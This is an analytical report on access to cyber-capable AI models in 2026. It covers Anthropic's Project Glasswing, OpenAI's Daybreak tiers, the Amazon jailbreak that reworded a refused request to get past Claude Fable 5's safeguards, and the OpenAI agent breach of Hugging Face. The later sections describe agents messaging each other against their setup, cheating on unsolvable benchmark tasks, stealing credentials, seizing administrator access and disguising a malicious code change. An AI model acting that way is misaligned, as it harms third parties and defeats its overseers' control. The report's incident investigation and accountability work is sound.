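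Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

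Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners. Ten were companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) and one was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

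### Anthropic's figures and the outside checks

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published enough detail about this scan to show what happened to the findings.

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
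|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking and Anthropic did the rest. They found that 91% of the flaws were real, but that the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real ones. This left 62% confirmed as both real and serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It did not explain how it chose the 1,752 that were checked, so the projection may be too high if the checkers started with the most convincing cases. The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive the findings directly.

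Other evidence came from organisations that used the model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and judged the model's rate of false alarms to be better than that of human testers. The UK's AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. These organisations have reputations to protect, and Mozilla is unlikely to have fixed flaws that weren't real. But they could run these tests only because they had access to the model, and Anthropic chose which of their results to include in its update.

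Outsiders can check a software flaw more easily than the refusal rate of a private filter. Once a maintainer has published a patch, anyone can examine it. For unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that does not reveal them. When the company releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. The hash does not show how the company found a flaw, so Anthropic's claim that the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering is much harder to test without access to the model.

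In October Anthropic announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July and that its own open-source scans had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners.

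According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), there were only 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, so the higher estimate roughly assumes that the members that did not reply had found nearly as many flaws as those that did. That is doubtful, since an organisation that found few flaws has less reason to answer a survey.

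### Who was admitted

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the general criterion was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

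The announcement did not name the participants. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency as reported participants. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which suggests that access for everyone else depended partly on persuasion.

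None of the launch partners was a university. Anthropic did not say in its announcements whether the unnamed organisations included any universities, so it is unclear whether any academic research group had access to Mythos Preview in those months, or on what terms. The criterion did not include skill at finding flaws, and would have favoured only universities that maintained software millions of people depend on.

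### OpenAI's programme and the August lockout

OpenAI's models also refuse requests that look malicious, and automated monitors watch for suspicious activity. These safeguards can block legitimate security work. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI vets users, and its models refuse fewer requests from those it approves. OpenAI offered a more permissive level by invitation only, and security researchers could express interest in it. In April 2026 it named the first participating organisations. According to *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026), they included security researchers, software security groups and large companies, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits alongside the launch.

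In August OpenAI divided access into two levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covered tasks such as scanning code, testing patches and analysing malware. Daybreak Red, which used a special model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, added work such as determining whether a newly discovered flaw is exploitable, SiliconANGLE reported. The change came after many defenders found that the leading companies' models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

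Later that month, some users lost access to Daybreak Blue. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports losing access without notice after having it for more than a month. Support staff said a technical issue was the cause and told the user to reapply. The new application was rejected with a message that the user's identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval. Another user reported losing access on 19 August after working with the model the day before.

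OpenAI later said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error," it wrote. It did not make clear whether the original approvals were mistakes or the users had qualified all along. Users could reapply under the current rules, but OpenAI did not guarantee that they would regain access, and its verification system did not allow appeals. Neither OpenAI nor the users in the thread said where the affected users were, so their statements do not show whether the lockout mainly affected researchers outside the United States and Europe.

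The lockout shows why researchers need the appeals process that Longpre and colleagues proposed, even when a company does not object to their research. A doctoral student who lost access halfway through an experiment would have received a public apology but had no reliable way to finish the work.

### Turning to open-weight models

Some researchers had already begun to look for other models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French article from July, reports complaints from several security specialists. Chris Thompson, head of the company RemoteThreat, had received inconsistent answers and found that the limits changed almost daily, even inside the vetted programmes. He thought this was pushing serious researchers towards models they could download, such as GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai.

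Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said the limits are hard to draw because asking a model to exploit a bug can be an essential step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing, but the same request helps an attacker. The DARPA contest relied on the same kind of confirmation when it awarded points for inputs that proved a flaw existed. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish defenders from attackers, which is the best argument for vetting people instead.

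Confidentiality was another reason, besides restrictions, to prefer a local model. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, worried that a sensitive flaw might leak through a cloud service or end up in training data, and better vetting would not have removed that worry.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, gives a first-hand account of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing the team's security requests. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, needed help more urgently in July, while responding to an attack by OpenAI's own agents. The closed models would not help, so it used GLM-5.2. According to teiss, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" needed stronger models without restrictions. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, but the refusals did happen. Neither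 account shows how many researchers switched to open models.

AI companies have reason to be wary, because attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into believing that they were doing defensive work. But refusing everyone also hurts defenders, and Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that it was doing so for little benefit. He wrote that attackers could now run an open-weight model nearly as capable as Mythos without being observed, while defenders could not get Mythos.

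### The academic benchmarks

Universities helped measure what these models can do. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, and building one is usually harder than finding the flaw. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, that measure how well models build exploits. In its May update, Anthropic calls both academic and says it supported their development, but does not name the researchers or universities that built them.

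Anthropic used the benchmarks to support its claims about Mythos Preview, which it said performed best on both. Z.ai used ExploitBench to advertise a competing model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 came behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests. GLM-5.3 beat both models on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws. The different rankings show why it is useful to measure exploitation separately from finding flaws.

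A shared benchmark makes it harder for a company to invent a test that suits its own model. But if only the developer and its chosen partners can run the model, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. SecureWorld's *Alert* said that an earlier GLM model's claimed parity with Mythos was difficult to verify, partly because outside researchers could not always test Mythos. Anthropic's support for the benchmarks doesn't make them unreliable, but the researchers would be in a stronger position if they could test new models without relying on the goodwill of a company whose results they might contradict.

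### Does a head start help?

The case for restricting Mythos Preview in April was strong. Anthropic had found serious, unrepaired flaws in software that almost everyone uses, and a public release would have given attackers the means to find them too. A few months' delay could protect people and organisations outside Glasswing, because repairs to software such as Linux reach them too.

But a delay helps only if developers use it to patch their software and users install the patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By October, developers had released over 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7%, though the reporting was incomplete and the most dangerous flaws may have been fixed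 first. That month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The delay might have been more useful if maintainers had received more money. Of the $104 million that Anthropic promised in April, only the $4 million in donations could be used to pay people directly. The rest was in credits, which can help maintainers write patches, but someone still has to review those patches. In August the company added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits. In October it began offering open-source projects free scans, which will find more flaws for maintainers to repair.

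The head start was also temporary. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's August results suggest the gap was closing, though Z.ai reported them itself. Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners at first, so even a company known for open models saw some value in a delay.

Early access to Mythos also gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, an advantage over smaller competitors. Four Comcast employees argue in an essay for Aspen Digital that letting AI companies choose who gets access distorts markets and leaves gaps in protection, because no AI company knows all the equipment on which essential services depend. They want public rules on who is eligible, what members must do and who coordinates access, similar to the rules that developed around coordinated disclosure. Comcast would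 be a plausible applicant, but the argument applies equally to a small hospital supplier or a university.

Anthropic had a good reason to start with large organisations, since their software affects the most people, but that does not explain why so few outsiders could check the company's claims. Anthropic could have admitted several university groups under the same security rules and disclosure deadlines as the partners. This would have added little risk and produced evidence that Anthropic did not control.

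### The White House and wider access

Elly Rostoum wrote in an essay for CEPA, a policy institute, that the White House initially opposed expanding access to Mythos beyond the first group of organisations because of security risks, while Anthropic wanted to add trusted ones. OpenAI argued for "controlled acceleration", meaning that trusted defenders should get strong models faster than criminals could adopt them. Rostoum thought Anthropic was behaving like a regulator because no government framework existed for deciding who should have access.

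Anthropic said its June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the government, which suggests the two sides had found some common ground. But later in June, an export directive took Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, offline together with Fable 5, a version with stronger cyber safeguards. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A June executive order had set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

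David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, disagreed with the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that he cited Hugging Face's experience as proof that safeguards had "impaired defensive security". He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would perform.

Anthropic then looked for ways to spread the benefits of Mythos without giving people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch. This is a sensible compromise for a company that wants to repair its code, but it is little use to a researcher who needs to send the model difficult requests and read its replies to learn how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold.

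### Access in December 2026

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing programme for vetted security professionals and published much more detailed criteria. The table shows the access levels that Anthropic and OpenAI offered at the start of December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and an OpenAI help page.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
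| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and building exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Advanced security tests and controlled research on flaws |

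All three of Anthropic's access levels include Mythos models. The company aims to decide on Defense Access requests within two days and Red Team Access requests within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. The government, which opposed wider access in the spring, now helps choose who receives the least restricted version.

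Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack challenges, five times each, with safeguards set for different access levels. Under Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 of the 50 attempts and the other four succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none and the model completed 34. Someone limited to Defense Access therefore could not measure what the model is capable of. The results do not show that Defense Access obstructs ordinary defensive work, since it is not meant for attacks.

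Individual users of OpenAI's models face a similar limit. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several older models, but individuals with only Blue get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6 Cyber requires Daybreak Red and a further approval.

Anthropic's rules explicitly allow universities to apply. A university's security staff can use the models to protect its systems, and a research group with Defense Access can look for flaws in other people's software if it follows the programme's rules and coordinates disclosure. An academic who applies alone cannot go beyond Defense Access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' in-house testers, security firms and government teams, but has no category for university laboratories. A security firm can qualify with one recent public credit for finding a flaw, while a laboratory with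 the same credit would have to persuade Anthropic that it fits one of the listed categories.

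## The Amazon report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards by rewording a request it had refused. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

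| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the White House and the Treasury Secretary about the finding |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its directive and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 14 June | Security specialists publish an open letter against the directive |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
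| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### How the finding reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The date is not public. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

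*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. In this account, Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies, which Axios did not name, called that night or the next morning.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

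Amazon has said little beyond a spokesperson's statement to reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. This leaves open whether the government had asked for the test. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The Miami Herald reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that a trusted partner "came forward" with a jailbreak, but Amazon could have come forward with the results of a test that officials had requested.

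Outsiders have also had to rely on secondhand descriptions of Amazon's report and of the tests the government says it ran itself. Semafor reported, again citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would help explain the government's haste, but no public evidence supports the suspicion. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations, the evaluators' names and the date it first raised concerns with Anthropic.

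### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and at least eight other models could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The company's first statement had described the findings as a few minor flaws that were already known, and had not mentioned exploit code.

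Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws or flaws they had planted, and that the model had done ordinary defensive work.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge this. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her, and she already had strong views on export controls after years of negotiating exemptions from earlier ones that accidentally covered defensive security work.

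The open letter came from a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. It asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls, SC Media reported. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 100 security professionals, including some academics, had signed by the next day. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

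Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that many specialists opposed the controls, but weak evidence about this jailbreak. Stamos later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said he had found no risks beyond those other public models pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

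Anthropic and the administration disagreed partly about what to measure. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers in Amazon's test with those of weaker models. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. This suggests officials were worried about what else the underlying model might do for someone who got past its safeguards.

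A test on known and planted flaws can't show whether the technique would let Fable 5 find flaws in much harder code that weaker models miss. Someone would have to try it on such code and compare the models. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described cover only the material in Amazon's report.

The government's reaction may have had causes besides the jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the government had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

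Officials also complained that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's finding, although a source close to the company denied that it had refused to act. The officials objected to Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly. The public evidence favors Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose.

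### Coordinated disclosure and the Fable 5 case

| Question | Coordinated disclosure | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears about it? | The developer first, then the public | Anthropic, then the White House and the Treasury |
| How long does the developer have? | Until a fix or an agreed date, often 90 days | About two days at most before the government knew |
| Who judges severity? | The finder and the developer, each of whom can make a case in public | The government, over Anthropic's objections |
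| When can outsiders check? | When the finder publishes | Only through other people's descriptions |

Amazon first told the developer, as is usual. Warning a government early is also reasonable if the finder thinks attackers could do serious damage before a fix is ready. But officials acted before Anthropic and Amazon had publicly agreed on whether there was anything to fix. By contrast, the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data published enough evidence for others to judge the problem.

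If Anthropic is right that other models behave the same way, the finding also concerned those models' developers. Coordinated disclosure would normally include them, but the directive applied only to Anthropic, and the other models stayed online.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. Nicholas Carlini, now at Anthropic, was among those due to meet Commerce Department officials. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted more. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements may be true, but outsiders would need CAISI's results to know how much the additional changes improved the model's security.

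### Amazon's interests

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and builds competing models. As an investor, it stood to lose from a shutdown, especially while Anthropic was preparing to go public. As a cloud supplier, it had reason to worry about attacks on its customers and about being blamed for a model it helped distribute. As a competitor, it might gain if customers left Claude.

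No public evidence shows that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor, and its investment in Anthropic makes that motive less likely. But Amazon has not said what it told officials, so its motives are hard to assess.

Google DeepMind reportedly made the opposite choice when it blocked a paper on ChatGPT's flaws. Both companies had business reasons to consider when they found a flaw in someone else's model. Publishing the flaw lets other people check the work, but it can damage a partnership. A private warning to the government can have much more effect than a paper while receiving much less scrutiny, which makes it attractive both to a company with a real emergency and to one that wants to harm a rival. Giving the developer the same evidence as the government, and publishing it after a fix, would make it harder to use a warning against a rival.

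The shutdown may also discourage future testing. Developers now have a reason to limit what their partners can test or whom they can tell, since a partner's report led to a product being taken off the market within days. Investors have a reason to keep the next finding quiet. A university group would have less money at stake, but it could not easily have done the same study, because Amazon's researchers also tried their requests on Mythos. Most professors also don't have calls with the White House where they could mention a jailbreak.

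### What a nationality rule does to a research group

US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it closed both models to everyone.

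A university usually knows its students' nationalities, but it would have to divide its research groups to comply. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 figures, about half of new computer science doctorates went to people who were not residents of the US or Canada. This only approximates the share who would lose access, because some foreign nationals are permanent residents. US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but the directive's wording made no exception for them.

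Suppose the rule excludes half of all doctoral students, spread randomly among research groups. The chance that a group of five has no excluded students is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Almost every group would have to keep some students away from the experiments, switch the whole project to another model or stop.

These effects on universities are inferences. The reported disruption mainly involved Anthropic's foreign staff and its customers in security and technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described the customers' frustration. The accounts of the shutdown do not mention any university project that it interrupted. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few academics could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Anthropic shut out Americans too, so the rule never left them with access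 that their foreign colleagues lacked.

A supervisor planning a three-year doctorate must now consider that some students could lose access to a closed model overnight. An open-weight model that the group has already downloaded carries less of this risk. It is unclear whether the government could lawfully use export controls this way. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed these powers for models that people use through an online service.

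### The new filter

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how common they were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had complained about excessive restrictions even before the new filter.

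Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Her first claim looks too strong if Anthropic's 99% figure is accurate, although that figure covers only one known technique, not adaptive attacks. The extra false alarms support her second claim.

When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself says Opus 4.8 can find all the flaws in Amazon's report and write the same exploit code, so the filter adds little protection against what Amazon demonstrated. It would mainly help by stopping people from using the technique on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve, the danger the public tests did not measure.

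### The severity scale and the HackerOne programme

The dispute lasted longer because nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began to draft a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, short for "Cyber Jailbreak Severity". It combines four scores:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
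| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a real attack takes little effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique |

A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, or "informational", without further assessment. The finding that took Fable 5 offline would probably get this rating if weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor, as Anthropic had, but described the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry.

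Giving most weight to capability gain makes sense because a safeguard does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline rises as other models improve. If several companies released equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of any one might score low because the others could provide the same help, even though attackers had become much more capable overall.

The last criterion, discoverability, could also affect publication. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero, while a public one gets the full score. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that publishing a jailbreak raises its official severity. A developer could use this to argue that researchers should stay silent, even when it has no fix planned.

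In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a similar framework, Kumari reported in *Explained*. It rates four closely related qualities from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reported that the forum was accepting comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. In late November, Anthropic's page still described the company's own scale as an early draft. So at the start of December, companies and governments still had no finished common scale.

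Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 around the time the model returned. In late November it was still inviting security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks, but the programme's page did not show how many it had received. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one through the programme should expect officials to hear about it.

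## Outside evaluators after the Hugging Face breach

Amazon's report on Fable 5 stayed private, but much more is public about a more serious incident the following month, July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each published an account. METR is an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests models or investigates incidents but is neither a developer nor a university department.

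### The breach and its discovery

OpenAI was using the academic benchmark ExploitGym to measure how well its models could build exploits. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents in the test ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

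Faults in the benchmark contributed to the breach. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. The benchmark's developers had not intended to set impossible tasks, and OpenAI chose how long to let the agents keep trying.

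Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its test systems, and a day later it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

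Each company had evidence the other lacked. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder had done on its servers. It had help from outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported in July. He inferred this from the agent's actions. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning and records of what they did before they reached Hugging Face.

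OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, includes some embarrassing facts. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to find similar activity in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Outsiders would probably not have learned these facts if OpenAI had left them out.

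### What METR could see

METR had just proposed a procedure for such cases in a July blog post, which The Decoder summarised. METR urged companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers examine the most serious ones. On 29 July it reached an agreement with OpenAI under which two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would investigate at OpenAI's offices.

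According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Six resembled questions in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

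The agreement omitted three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. According to OpenAI, agents later gained administrator access to parts of the company's own infrastructure on 19 July. METR did not examine this because it fell outside the agreed period.

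Within these limits, the team had deep access. It received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing each agent's actions and unedited reasoning. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The team could not query the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. It also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems directly.

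The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. METR discovered this by randomly sampling the agents' messages and looking for the agent that had written each one.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Messages traced to an agent in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 3 of 15 about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 on any subject |

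After the first visit, METR proposed that OpenAI provide much broader data. OpenAI preferred to use the existing set because assembling the rest would take too long, and METR agreed on condition that it could describe the gaps. In its second draft, METR warned that most of the activity related to the attack was probably missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the METR team back to study about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen.

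METR concludes that the agents in the final set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. This is probably true, but it is stated a little too confidently for a sample of 100. If the true share were exactly 95%, a sample of that size would still produce a result at least this high about 4% of the time.

The episode shows that an invited investigator's bargaining power comes from being free to report the limits of its access. METR could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, but OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could publish the scope and terms of its work. A report saying that investigators had seen less than a third of the evidence would have been of little use to OpenAI as reassurance. METR does not say that this is why OpenAI supplied more, and it praises the company's willingness to share data. But if a contract barred evaluators from describing what they had not seen,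 the company would be under much less pressure to show it to them.

### Redactions and unreliable assistants

OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, except where the report states otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is valuable, but readers have to trust METR for it.

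Time was a more serious limit. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the team did not notice for some time. In one case it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was studying. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

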